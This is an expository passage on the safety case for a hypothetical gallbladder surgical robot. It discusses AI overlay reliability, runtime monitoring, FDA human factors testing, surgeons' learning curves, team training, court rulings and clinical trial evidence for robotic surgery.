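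**Unfamiliar images.** A typical image model will give an answer for any picture, even one unlike anything in its training. The maker can test for this by showing the software images from operations on the stomach or appendix, where it should mark nothing. The maker can also take pictures that the overlay gets right, make them slightly darker, redder or smokier, and check that the mark stays in the same place. Dong and colleagues count this second kind of evidence towards their estimate of reliability because learned models are notoriously sensitive to small changes.

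During an operation nobody can check the mark against the duct's true position, but a runtime monitor, which is separate software, can look for signs that the mark is wrong. If tissue moves at no more than 20 mm a second, the duct can shift only a third of a millimetre between two frames, after correcting for camera movement. A mark that jumps 5 mm must therefore have been wrong before or after the jump. The monitor could also compare two models that the maker trained separately, and hide the mark when they disagree.

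A monitor that hides wrong marks will also hide some correct ones. Suppose that in 1,000 operations the overlay marks the duct correctly in 950, marks the wrong place in 20 and draws nothing in 30. If the monitor hides 80% of the wrong marks and 10% of the correct ones, only 4 wrong marks remain. But surgeons see no mark in 141 operations, about one in seven, and in 95 of those the overlay had been right. The maker has to decide whether surgeons will accept this and make sure that they don't take a missing mark to mean there is no duct.

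Switching off the overlay is safe because the surgeon still has an ordinary picture. If the software were placing the clips, a monitor that stopped it halfway through closing an artery would leave the surgeon with an urgent problem and no warning.

The figure of 90% for the software's misses that surgeons notice has to be measured in a trial with surgeons, using ducts that the software missed. These tend to be buried ducts, which surgeons also find difficult. If surgeons noticed 95% of the misses in patients with little inflammation, 90% in inflamed ones and 40% in badly scarred ones, then by the breakdown above 1.2% of ducts would be missed by both the software and the surgeon, rather than 0.5%.

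A study with planted AI misses could distinguish a surgeon catch rate of 90% from one of 50% with about 20 misses in each group. At the realistic rate of one miss in 20 operations, each group would need about 400 simulated operations. Planting misses more often would require fewer operations, but surgeons who meet a miss in every other operation will become suspicious. Such a study would probably overestimate the surgeons' vigilance, and a maker that uses one should state this limitation in the safety case.

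### What the template assumes

The template by Bagheri and colleagues has one branch for the learned part and another for whatever acts on its output. The second branch assumes that the learned part is right, which is never quite true. If an overlay is right in 95% of operations, the argument does not cover the other 5%, where the injuries are likely to be. The claim about the surgeon therefore needs to be paired with a claim about what happens when the overlay's mark is wrong.

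Surgeons learn from the overlay's record and change how closely they check it, whereas the artificial pancreas's dosing program responds to a given prediction the same way in its second year as in its first. The two branches are therefore linked, because the quality of the learned part affects how the surgeon acts on its output.

This weakens one advantage of the split, which was that the maker could replace the AI model without reopening the whole case. If the new model misses fewer ducts, or misses them in different patients, surgeons may check less often or in the wrong places. Even if the maker has agreed with the regulator in advance how it can update the software, it would have to pass the old accuracy test and also measure again how many of the new model's misses surgeons catch.

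## Testing and training the surgeon and the team

The gallbladder robot's safety case relies on people to do much more than catch the overlay's mistakes. The bedside surgeon has to take over within a minute if the link fails, and a nurse may have to free a closed instrument by hand during a power cut. Makers test these tasks in a human factors validation study, in which people similar to the intended users work with the finished device in a simulated setting while observers record what goes wrong.

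### Choosing the tasks and the people

Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering, the maker describes the users and the setting, looks for mistakes that could cause harm, improves the design through small trials and then tests the final version. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes much the same process. The agency revised the document in August 2026 but did not change its core expectations, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

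The FDA wants the final test to include every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Only the severity of the harm counts, because the FDA holds that nobody can estimate the probability of a use error well and that many errors come to light only when people try the device. Freeing a closed instrument by hand is therefore a critical task even if a team has to do it only once in 10,000 operations.

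| Critical task | Who does it | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong bile duct mark | Console surgeon | The mark moves to the wrong duct just before the surgeon places a clip |
| Look at the room without moving the instruments | Console surgeon | The anaesthetist calls out that the patient's blood pressure is falling |
| Take over from a remote surgeon | Bedside surgeon | The link fails with a clip half closed |
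| Open closed jaws by hand and move the arms away | Bedside surgeon and nurse | The robot stops while an artery is bleeding |

The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. It counts groups as distinct if they do different tasks or if their backgrounds would change how they use the device. The gallbladder robot has at least four such groups: bedside surgeons, nurses, console surgeons new to robots, and console surgeons who bring habits from a da Vinci. The test would therefore need at least 60 people. The maker's employees should not take part, and for a US submission the participants should live in the United States.

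Participants should get the same training as real users, then a break before the test, because people forget. The FDA accepts an hour's break in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. Both are short for this robot, since a nurse might not need the hand release until a year after the course. The maker could bring some participants back after three months and test them again without warning.

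### What 15 people can show

If a proportion p of users would make a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of revealing an error that 10% of users make, but only about a 14% chance of revealing one that 1% make. The maker would need about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer error.

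Having each participant repeat a task makes a test more likely to reveal occasional slips, but not errors caused by a lasting misunderstanding. If every user slips once in 100 attempts, a test in which 15 people make ten attempts each has a 78% chance of revealing the slip. If instead one user in 100 has misunderstood the control and gets it wrong every time, the chance is 14% however many attempts each person makes, because the error appears only if the test includes such a user.

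The FDA's figure of 15 participants comes partly from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that appeared among the 60 people, and an error that 1% of users make had less than an even chance of appearing. The FDA calls the testing it recommends primarily qualitative, meant to find faults in the design and their causes, and sets no acceptable error rate.

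Citing "no errors among 15 users" as an error rate in a safety case misuses the test, because at 95% confidence as many as 18% of users might still make the error. The maker has to get its rates from larger studies, such as the test of 60 teams taking over after a link failure.

### From an error to its cause

Observers record errors and close calls, in which a participant starts to make a mistake but recovers. They interview each participant afterwards, because people often do not notice their own mistakes. The FDA rules out asking participants to think aloud during the test at this stage, because it would change how they behave.

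Suppose two of the 15 bedside surgeons use the hand release before anyone has pressed the emergency stop, so the arm could move as the jaws open. In the interviews, one says they thought the release also cut the power. The other says they saw a red light and assumed somebody had pressed the stop.

A better fix than a bolder warning in the manual or ten more minutes of training is to put a cover over the release and have it cut power to the motors when lifted, so the order of the steps no longer matters. The maker then retests that part of the design, including whether people can find and open the cover with blood on their gloves. The warning or the training would be cheaper, but the FDA won't accept either without new test data showing that it works.

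Since 1 August 2026 the FDA has used a second guidance document to decide how much of this work a maker should submit. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains the three categories. The maker of the gallbladder robot would send a full report with test results, because the robot is new, has critical tasks and has a complex interface. For some other devices a written rationale or a short summary is enough, though Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, expects reviewers to ask for the results anyway.

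In one of the FDA's examples, a maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen unchanged, and the FDA asks only for a conclusion and a summary. The FDA could well treat a better model for the bile duct overlay the same way. The maker should still retest surgeons' vigilance with the new model, whether or not the FDA asks for the results.

### How many operations it takes to learn

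A validation study tests whether people can use the controls, but it takes far longer to find out whether they can perform surgery well with them.

Researchers often trace a surgeon's progress with a cumulative sum chart. Suppose that surgeons normally convert 5% of cases of a certain operation to open surgery. The line rises by 0.95 after each conversion and falls by 0.05 after each operation without one, so it climbs while the surgeon converts more than 5% of cases and drops once the surgeon converts fewer. Researchers commonly report the number of operations up to the peak as the length of the learning curve. If they had set the target at 10%, the peak might have come earlier for the same surgeon.

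Choices like this help explain why published figures differ so much. For removing the prostate, *Robotic Surgery* (Kirkpatrick and LaGrange, 2016) gives a range of 40 to 250 operations, while *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some authorities put mastery at more than 800. *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery* (Nocera, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that inconsistent definitions make learning-curve studies hard to compare.

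A surgeon's speed usually levels off before safety does. In *From practice to perfection*, which covers 1,281 robotic hysterectomies by six surgeons, operating time levelled off after about 50 operations, but complications were still falling beyond 150. For robotic removal of the rectum, *Minimally Invasive Surgical Approaches to Colorectal Cancer* puts the learning curve at 12 to 35 operations for operating time and 32 to 75 overall. A hospital that signs surgeons off once they reach a normal speed will sign many of them off too early.

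Good teaching may shorten the learning curve. *Learning curves and outcomes of robotic colorectal surgery* describes a surgeon who learned on a system with two consoles, which lets a trainer take over. The surgeon's learning curve reached turning points after 16 to 28 operations, depending on the type. The paper covers only one surgeon, who had laparoscopic experience, so the result may be due as much to the surgeon as to the second console.

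Gallbladder removal has a longer learning curve than any of these except the highest prostate figure. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that surgeons need 300 to 450 operations to match the laparoscopic rate of bile duct injury. The estimate is high partly because that is a demanding measure. A surgeon who does two operations a week would need about three years to reach 300. The later part of the curve is uncertain because few of the surgeons studied had done even ten.

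In the meantime, a hospital that moved 400 gallbladder removals from laparoscopy to the robot could expect about two extra bile duct injuries, if its patients and surgeons were similar to those in the Medicare data. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, even low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had a higher injury rate (0.47%) than high-risk patients who had laparoscopy (0.33%).

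Inexperience is a plausible cause, because surgeons often use gallbladder removal, an operation they already know, to build their robotic skills or to qualify for robotic work at their hospital. The billing records are not enough to prove this. If inexperience is the cause, the usual advice to start with easy patients means that the least experienced robotic surgeons operate on the patients with the least to gain from a robot.

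### The team around the robot

When a surgeon works at a console, the surgeon cannot see the assistant nod and the assistant cannot see where the surgeon is looking. Keenan and colleagues list this separation among the risks of robotic surgery because it slows instrument changes and the response to an emergency. Teams usually compensate by saying everything aloud and repeating it back. For example, the surgeon asks the assistant to remove the instrument in arm two, the assistant answers "arm two, jaws open?", and nothing moves until the surgeon confirms.

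A surgeon wearing a headset may be facing a nurse while the screens show only the operating field. On the gallbladder robot, a light on the front of the headset could show which view is on, so that colleagues know whether the surgeon can see their gestures.

Delay is most dangerous during undocking, which means detaching the robot's arms from the patient and moving them away. If an artery is bleeding at 300 ml a minute and nobody can control it through the keyholes, the patient loses 900 ml in the three minutes a team might take to undock. That is nearly a fifth of an adult's blood, lost before the surgeon can open the abdomen. Undocking in one minute would reduce the loss by 600 ml.

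Teams get faster by drilling with the real cart, a dummy patient and a stopwatch. Each person needs one job. The anaesthetist calls for blood, the nurse opens the instrument set for open surgery, and the assistant keeps pressure on the artery while somebody else removes the robot's arms. The console surgeon needs time to scrub, so the bedside surgeon is in charge for the first few minutes.

Hospital rotas can leave an operation without a nurse who has done the drill. If ten of a hospital's 20 theatre nurses have done it and two are assigned to each operation at random, about one operation in four will have no trained nurse. The hospital has to train nearly everyone or arrange the rota around those it has trained.

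Teams also need to agree in advance when to stop using the robot. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange discuss a prostate operation in which the arms did not respond as expected. The surgeon persisted, and the operation took twice as long as planned. The patient then bled from an artery damaged during the operation and needed several more operations. It isn't clear from the account whether the faulty arms caused the damage, but a rule such as "two restarts, then convert" would have meant the decision wasn't left to a surgeon already committed to carrying on.

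### Who is responsible for training

The FDA says its job is to ensure that makers run adequate training programmes for new and experienced users. For some new types of device, it makes validated training a special control, a condition that every device of the type must meet. It also expects hospitals to check that surgeons and other staff have suitable training and credentials, and advises users to train on each model because models work differently.

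Intuitive states that it trains people only in using the da Vinci, not in surgical procedures or technique, and that it is not responsible for credentialing, the process by which a hospital decides what a surgeon may do there. The proctors, experienced surgeons who supervise a newcomer's first operations, are independent contractors.

The two positions leave nobody outside the hospital with a clear duty to make sure a surgeon can remove a gallbladder safely with a robot. Professional societies could fill the gap, and people have been asking them to for years. At an FDA meeting in 2015, Intuitive and surgeons disagreed about who should lead training, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). A year later, Kirkpatrick and LaGrange found no universal standard for training or credentialing, although the American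 Urological Association had issued recommendations. The Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026), a meeting agenda, still lists proctoring, competence tracking and credentialing that isn't tied to one maker as discussion topics.

Hospitals commonly assess a surgeon over a few proctored operations, which is too few to estimate the surgeon's results reliably. Kirkpatrick and LaGrange put the complication rate of robotic prostate removal at around 10%. A surgeon with twice that rate would still have a 64% chance of completing two proctored operations without a complication, and a 41% chance of completing four. The proctor therefore has to judge the surgeon's technique, and the hospital has to keep tracking complications after proctoring ends.

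Some hospitals also ask makers to shorten their courses or send fewer staff, according to lawyers writing for JD Supra. If the gallbladder robot's maker agreed, it would undermine its safety case. The FDA treats a validation test as invalid if its participants had different training from real users, so the test results would not cover a surgeon who took a half-length course.

### What the courts have decided

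In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a surgeon in Washington State, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals and two proctored robotic ones. This was his first robotic one without a proctor. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor had an index of 39 and had had three such operations. His rectum tore during the removal, Bildsten converted to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor was left incontinent and unable to walk unaided, and died about four years later.

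The surgeon and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court overturned it and ordered a new trial. The court held that a maker must also warn the hospital that buys the device, because the hospital needs to know the risks to set its credentialing rules. It compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

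The ruling does not create a duty to train. Taylor's side argued for one at trial but dropped the argument before the case reached the Washington Supreme Court. The ruling is also the law in only one state, and lawyers who defend companies dislike it. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls it an unwarranted expansion, and Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. Still, a maker loses little by sending its warnings to the hospital as well as the surgeon.

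A warning might not have protected Taylor. His hospital required surgeons to do two proctored operations, and other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts at the trial testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the device.

Most lawsuits over robotic surgery are about the surgeon. Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Negligent surgery was the most common claim, and the defence won 78% of the verdicts in the later half of the period. Nearly a third of the claims alleged a lack of informed consent, which the review links to patients not knowing how little robotic experience their surgeon had. Hospitals can address this at little expense by telling patients how much robotic experience the surgeon has.

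### Keeping the skills for conversion

Every fallback plan for the robot ends with a surgeon finishing the operation by laparoscopy or open surgery, and surgeons disagree about whether enough of them will keep the skills to do so. The worry is greatest for operations now done mostly with robots. By 2016 US surgeons used a robot for more than 85% of prostate removals, according to Kirkpatrick and LaGrange, so a trainee who attends 40 might see six done without one.

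*Is robotic colorectal surgery worth the cost?*, a review of 27 earlier reviews, reports that surgeons using robots convert less often once they are past the learning curve. Some people find this reassuring, but it also gives surgeons less practice at converting, and the conversions that remain are likely to be the hardest. Surgeons can also call a colleague, as Bildsten did, but a colleague 20 minutes away is little help with a bleeding artery.

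The problem is smaller so far for gallbladder removal, because less than 4% of these operations in the Medicare records for 2010 to 2021 were robotic. But Kalata and colleagues found that use of the robot grew 37-fold between 2010 and 2019. Laparoscopy has already made open gallbladder removal uncommon, so many surgeons who can still fall back on laparoscopy have little practice at the open operation they would need if laparoscopy also failed.

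The maker can include the bedside surgeon's skill in its safety claim, for example by requiring the surgeon to have removed at least 25 gallbladders by laparoscopy in the past year and to be competent to open the abdomen. A hospital that moved all its gallbladder operations to the robot would have no surgeon who met this requirement a year later, so it would need to keep doing some of them by laparoscopy.

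## Gathering clinical evidence

Part of the gallbladder robot's top claim is that major bile duct injuries should be no more frequent than in laparoscopic surgery on similar patients. Reliable brakes, a sharp picture and a well-drilled team make this more likely, but the maker has to study patients to find out whether the claim is true.

### When a maker has to study patients

Bench tests show whether a robot moves, stops and displays as designed, but not how a patient heals. The limits on the da Vinci 5's force feedback, for example, came from a study of patients. Animal studies can show healing, but a healthy pig doesn't have a gallbladder scarred by years of inflammation, and researchers don't follow pigs for five years to see whether a cancer comes back.

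A maker therefore needs evidence from patients when a harm depends on healing, on the disease or on surgeons' choices about whom to operate on. It can usually test a brighter lamp without patients. In the United States, researchers must get an investigational device exemption before testing a device on people if it could seriously harm them. The telesurgery study in Florida has this exemption.

### What each kind of study can answer

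In a single-arm study, every patient has the operation with the new robot, and the researchers compare the results with a fixed target or with earlier patients. A few dozen to a few hundred patients are enough to find out whether surgeons can finish the operation and whether a common complication appears. Good results may only mean that the surgeons picked easy patients.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to surgery with or without the robot, so the groups should differ only by luck and by the treatment. This is the best way to find out whether the robot itself makes patients better or worse off. But trials are expensive, often use expert surgeons, and are usually too small to detect a change in the rate of an injury that happens once in 500 operations.

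Registries record what happens to everyone who has a certain operation at participating hospitals, sometimes for years. They can reveal rare and late injuries to patients treated by ordinary surgeons. But because surgeons choose which patients have robotic surgery, a difference in results may come from differences between the patients rather than the robot.

The FDA accepts registries, insurance claims, hospital records and device data as possible evidence, provided the data are relevant and reliable. *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (Ahmad, 2026) explains the guidance that the agency published in December 2025. For the gallbladder robot, a hospital bill that records "robotic" would be of little use unless it also named the robot and showed whether the bile duct overlay was on.

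Researchers should also finish their analysis plan before they see the outcomes. If a robot makes no difference and a researcher checks 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A study may need an exemption if collecting the data influences how doctors treat patients. A registry that only records surgeons' choices probably wouldn't need one, but a registry that randomly assigns patients to an uncleared robot almost certainly would.

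### What randomised trials have found

Surgeons were already using robots for most US prostate removals before anyone published a large trial of the method. A trial published in *The Lancet* in 2016 randomised 326 men in Brisbane to open or robotic surgery. Twelve weeks later, neither urinary nor sexual function differed significantly between the groups. The average urinary function score was 83.8 out of 100 after open surgery and 82.5 after robotic surgery. A different surgeon operated on each group, so the results could reflect differences between the surgeons as well as between the techniques.

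The BJUI editorial *Randomised Controlled Trials in Robotic Surgery* lists several trials of bladder removal that also found no difference in complications or quality of life. It suggests that many of these trials were too small and that the prostate result is unlikely to change what surgeons do. It also reports that many patients in two other trials refused to have their treatment assigned at random.

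Patients' preferences can distort a trial even after they have enrolled. In *Open versus robotic-assisted partial nephrectomy in patients with intermediate/high-complexity kidney tumours*, Kuusk reports on OpeRa, a trial at 12 German hospitals that compared robotic with open surgery to remove part of a kidney. It enrolled only 240 of the planned 606 patients. Of the 117 patients assigned to open surgery, 27 did not have it, compared with 6 of the 123 assigned to robotic surgery. Complications within 30 days followed 37% of the robotic operations and 46% of the open ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The more serious complications were more frequent after robotic surgery, with 13 among 112 patients, compared with 7 among 89 after open surgery. Robotic patients had less pain and left hospital sooner, but their operations took longer, and by three months the differences in pain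 and quality of life had disappeared.

The anatomical case for using a robot is strongest in rectal surgery, because surgeons have to work deep in a narrow pelvis, close to the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. The two main trials comparing robotic with laparoscopic surgery, ROLARR and the newer REAL, reached different results. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* is the source for ROLARR's design and main result, *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* for its functional results, and *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* for the REAL figures.

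| | ROLARR | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 471, at 29 sites in 10 countries | 1,171 analysed, at 11 Chinese hospitals |
| Surgeons | Varied robotic experience | All past their learning curve |
| Main outcome | Conversion to open surgery | Return of the cancer in or near the pelvis within three years |
| Robotic result | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Laparoscopic result | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Could be chance? | Yes | Unlikely |
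| Bladder and sexual function | No significant difference at six months | Better after robotic surgery |

*Essential Updates 2024–2026* explains that ROLARR's researchers chose conversion to open surgery as their measure because it was regarded as the most direct sign of whether jointed instruments and a steady view help in the pelvis. The trial may have missed a real effect, since an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the conversion rate from 12.2% to 8.1% would require about 850 patients in each group. The robotic operations also took longer and cost about $1,100 more each.

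REAL is the best evidence so far that a robot can improve a cancer result, but its percentages correspond to only about 9 recurrences with the robot and 23 without. At those rates, surgeons would have to use the robot on about 42 patients to prevent one recurrence within three years. Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* pools four trials with 1,952 patients, but about 60% of them came from REAL, so the pooled result depends heavily on the same 11 hospitals.

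The surgeons' experience is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the trials. ROLARR's results are closer to what a hospital can expect when it first adopts a robot, and REAL's are closer to what it can expect from its experts some years later. A maker that runs a trial with experts should limit its claim to experts, or show separately that its training produces experts.

Records of ordinary practice can show better results for robotic surgery than randomised trials do. *Essential updates 2022–2023* describes a nationwide Japanese study of rectal cancer patients that found fewer conversions to open surgery and fewer deaths in hospital with robotic surgery. In the randomised trial ROLARR, 0.9% of patients in each group died within 30 days. The Japanese patients may have benefited more from robotic surgery, or their surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for it.

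### The LACC trial

Surgeons can treat early cervical cancer by removing the womb and the tissue around it. For decades they did this through a large incision. Laparoscopic and robotic surgery then became common, and guidelines accepted them based on retrospective studies. According to *Surgical Treatment for Early Cervical Cancer in the HPV Era*, those studies found less blood loss, shorter hospital stays, fewer complications and no worse survival than with open surgery.

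In the LACC trial, researchers at 33 centres randomly assigned women to open surgery or to laparoscopic or robotic surgery between 2008 and 2017, expecting to show that the newer techniques were no worse. The safety monitoring committee stopped the trial early because of an imbalance in deaths, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. By then, the researchers had enrolled 631 of the planned 740 women.

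An estimated 86.0% of the women were alive and free of cancer four and a half years after laparoscopic or robotic surgery, compared with 96.5% after open surgery. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives three-year survival as 93.8% and 99.0% respectively, or about one extra death for every 19 women who had laparoscopic or robotic surgery. Their cancer was also about four times as likely to come back in or near the pelvis, according to *Radical Hysterectomy for Early Stage Cervical Cancer*.

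Only 50 of the 319 women in the newer-technique group had robotic surgery, so LACC cannot show whether the robot did better or worse than hand-held laparoscopic instruments. It also wasn't designed to find the cause of the harm. Some surgeons suspect that the instrument used to move the womb, or the gas that inflates the abdomen, spreads tumour cells. The earlier studies may have missed the harm because surgeons tended to offer the newer techniques to women with smaller tumours.

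### Choosing what to measure

A study that followed the LACC patients for only 30 days would have missed the harm, because the cancers came back over months and years. So when deciding how long to follow patients, a maker should consider what the operation is for and how long a failure takes to appear.

If a gallbladder operation damages a bile duct, bile leaks appear early, but the duct can also narrow slowly, which *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* classes as a late complication. Kalata and colleagues counted repairs for a year after each operation, and the gallbladder robot's maker should follow its patients for at least that long.

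An outcome that is easy to count can also mislead. According to Mukadam and colleagues, the odds of conversion to open surgery in large databases are about half as high for robotic gallbladder removal as for laparoscopic. This may be a safety advantage, but a surgeon who converts when the anatomy is unclear is protecting the bile duct, while one who carries on and cuts it has avoided a conversion. Medicare records show more bile duct injuries with the robot, so a maker that reported only conversions could make a more harmful operation look safer.

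*Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* (Abou Assali, Li and colleagues, 2025) used conversion, together with operations that removed only part of the gallbladder, as its main comparison. The study used Intuitive's database of hospital records, and some of the researchers worked for Intuitive. None of this makes the results wrong, but a reviewer should ask for the bile duct injury data first.

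Broad outcomes can also hide a specific harm. In Kalata's study, 20.5% of robotic patients and 20.6% of laparoscopic patients had some complication within 30 days, and a threefold difference in a rare injury barely changes totals that large.

### What the bile duct data can and cannot prove

The patients Kalata and colleagues compared differed in ways that could bias the result in either direction. More of the robotic patients had at least two other illnesses (79% against 77%), but they were slightly younger, fewer had an inflamed gallbladder (78% against 88%), and more had a planned operation (34% against 15%). On balance, the robotic operations look easier, which makes their higher injury rate more worrying.

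Experience explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Major injuries occurred in 1.1% of robotic patients at the hospitals that did the fewest robotic gallbladder removals and 0.6% at those that did the most, which is still about two and a half times the laparoscopic rate. A busy hospital can still have inexperienced surgeons, so we can't tell from these rates how an expert would do.

In the records, planned operations led to more injuries than urgent ones in both groups, although urgent patients usually have more inflammation. This may be because the study covered only patients whom the hospital admitted or kept under observation. It left out people who went straight home after a planned operation, so the remaining planned patients may have been unusually difficult cases. The records also cover only people aged 66 and over, so even the laparoscopic rate of 0.2% may not apply to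 the younger adults in the gallbladder robot's claim.

Other records disagree about the size of the gap, and some find none:

- Among 844,000 urgent operations on privately insured patients between 2016 and 2021, robotic and laparoscopic surgery had similar rates of bile duct injury, but robotic patients had more complications and longer stays, according to OR Manager's *Study: Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care* (2025).
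- A Mayo Clinic study adjusted for the severity of the disease and for each surgeon's learning curve. The American College of Surgeons summarises it as contrary evidence, in which the robot may reduce injuries in complex cases.
- A newer study of nearly 380,000 Medicare patients found more than double the risk with the robot, whose share of operations rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023, according to Feedbagel's *Study: Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, a news summary.

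The Mayo result may reflect the experience of one organisation's surgeons. The Medicare result covers hospitals of every kind, so a maker selling to all of them should plan for that result.

Bile duct injuries rose from about 0.1% of gallbladder operations to as much as 0.6% when surgeons moved from open surgery to laparoscopy, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Standard Cholangiography, Intravenous, and Intracholecystic Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography*. In one analysis of 307,788 operations, the laparoscopic rate then fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in the early 2010s. Robotic rates may fall in the same way, but patients suffered extra injuries before the laparoscopic rate came down.

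Steadier instruments may not be enough to prevent bile duct injuries, because they don't stop a surgeon from cutting the wrong duct by mistake. In Behind the Knife's *Journal Review in Minimally Invasive Surgery*, surgeons discuss earlier research in which the most common injury came from mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and deliberately cutting it. The gallbladder robot's overlay addresses this cause, so the maker should test whether surgeons who use it make the mistake less often.

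### A study plan for the gallbladder robot

The comparator in the top claim is laparoscopy, and the laparoscopic patients should have their operations during the same years as the robotic patients. Among Medicare patients, the laparoscopic rate fell from 0.3% in 2010 to 0.1% in 2019, so a target based on an old figure would be easy for a maker to meet.

The size of the study depends on how large an increase the maker wants to rule out. Ruling out one extra injury per 1,000 operations takes about 25,000 patients in each group, while ruling out two extra takes only about 6,200. But a robot that really caused one extra injury per 1,000, 50% more than laparoscopy, would have about a 30% chance of passing the smaller study.

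Neither study is practical before the device is on sale, so the maker needs an earlier sign of danger. One candidate is how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety, which means clearing away fat and scar tissue until they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder, its duct and its artery. Surgeons are taught to do this before cutting either one. If they achieve it in 60% of laparoscopic operations (an invented figure), a randomised trial with about 300 patients in each group could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points with the robot. Experts could score recordings of the operations, but they would recognise the robot's instruments and so know which group they were watching.

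The critical view is still an indirect measure, like the short hospital stays that made the newer cervical operations look good, so a registry would have to check it against actual injuries after the robot's release. If 100 hospitals each did 125 operations a year with the gallbladder robot, the registry would reach 25,000 in two years, and laparoscopic patients at the same hospitals would provide a comparison. The registry would need to record the state of each patient's gallbladder and the number of robotic operations the surgeon had done, because differences in these two things make the Medicare results hard to interpret.

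### Robotic mastectomy and the limits of a tool claim

A maker can claim that its robot is a good tool for holding, cutting and sewing tissue through small openings. The maker can also claim that the robot treats a disease as well as the standard operation does. The second claim needs far more evidence, and the two have come into conflict in breast surgery.

In February 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy, and cited limited, preliminary evidence of worse long-term survival after robotic surgery for women's cancers. That April, a breast surgeon at the University of Pennsylvania argued in The Cancer Letter's *Penn's Brooks* (2019) that researchers should follow cancer outcomes for years, not just 30 days.

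According to The Hospitalist, the FDA repeated its warning in August 2021, four weeks after Medscape reported that researchers running mastectomy trials either weren't collecting cancer outcomes or weren't treating them as the main measure. The FDA's requests for such trials included long-term data on recurrence and survival and rules for stopping early, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency also urged hospitals, professional societies and manufacturers to set up registries. Intuitive responded by confirming that no robot had clearance or approval for mastectomy, according to BioWorld's *FDA, Intuitive spar over robotically assisted surgery devices for mastectomy*.

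Shapiro and Mullen (2021), lawyers who advise device makers, objected in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*. They argue that a robot helps a surgeon operate and is not itself a cancer treatment. They add that many other things affect whether a cancer returns, and that the FDA does not judge hand-held instruments by survival. They would end the agency's review at about 30 days and leave the rest to doctors, since US law protects doctors' freedom to use a legally sold device.

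LACC is the best answer to them, because it randomly assigned women to a surgical technique and the technique affected how many survived. But 84% of the operations in the group with worse survival used ordinary laparoscopic instruments, which supports the lawyers' complaint that the FDA singles out robots. If the surgical route affects the cancer, it does so whichever instruments the surgeon uses. That is a better reason to ask for cancer data on new surgical techniques in general than to exempt robots.

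The FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a single-incision version of the robot, for nipple-sparing mastectomy on 15 December 2025. The FDA's published summary describes a test on one cadaver and a randomised comparison of 26 robotic patients with 27 who had open surgery. One robotic patient and six open patients had serious complications, and the robotic operations took about 43 minutes longer per breast. The summary contains no data on recurrence or survival. The clearance covers the procedures and does not mention treating cancer, so it is formally a tool claim, a distinction that patients with breast cancer may miss.

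The comparison came from a trial that had planned to enrol 204 patients. The investigators, who included Brooks, stopped at 74 because the FDA had cleared the device, according to the American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Robotic Reboot* (2026). *A Prospective, Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of the da Vinci SP* (Kopkash, Piltin and colleagues, 2026) reports serious complications in three patients who had robotic surgery and eight who had open surgery, and cancer at or too near the edge of the removed tissue in six patients in each group. The society's announcement says the robot improved patient satisfaction, but none of the differences in the scores was statistically significant.

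No patient's cancer had returned. With only 37 patients in the robotic group, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as about 8%, and some had been followed for only weeks or months. The investigators plan to follow everyone for five years.

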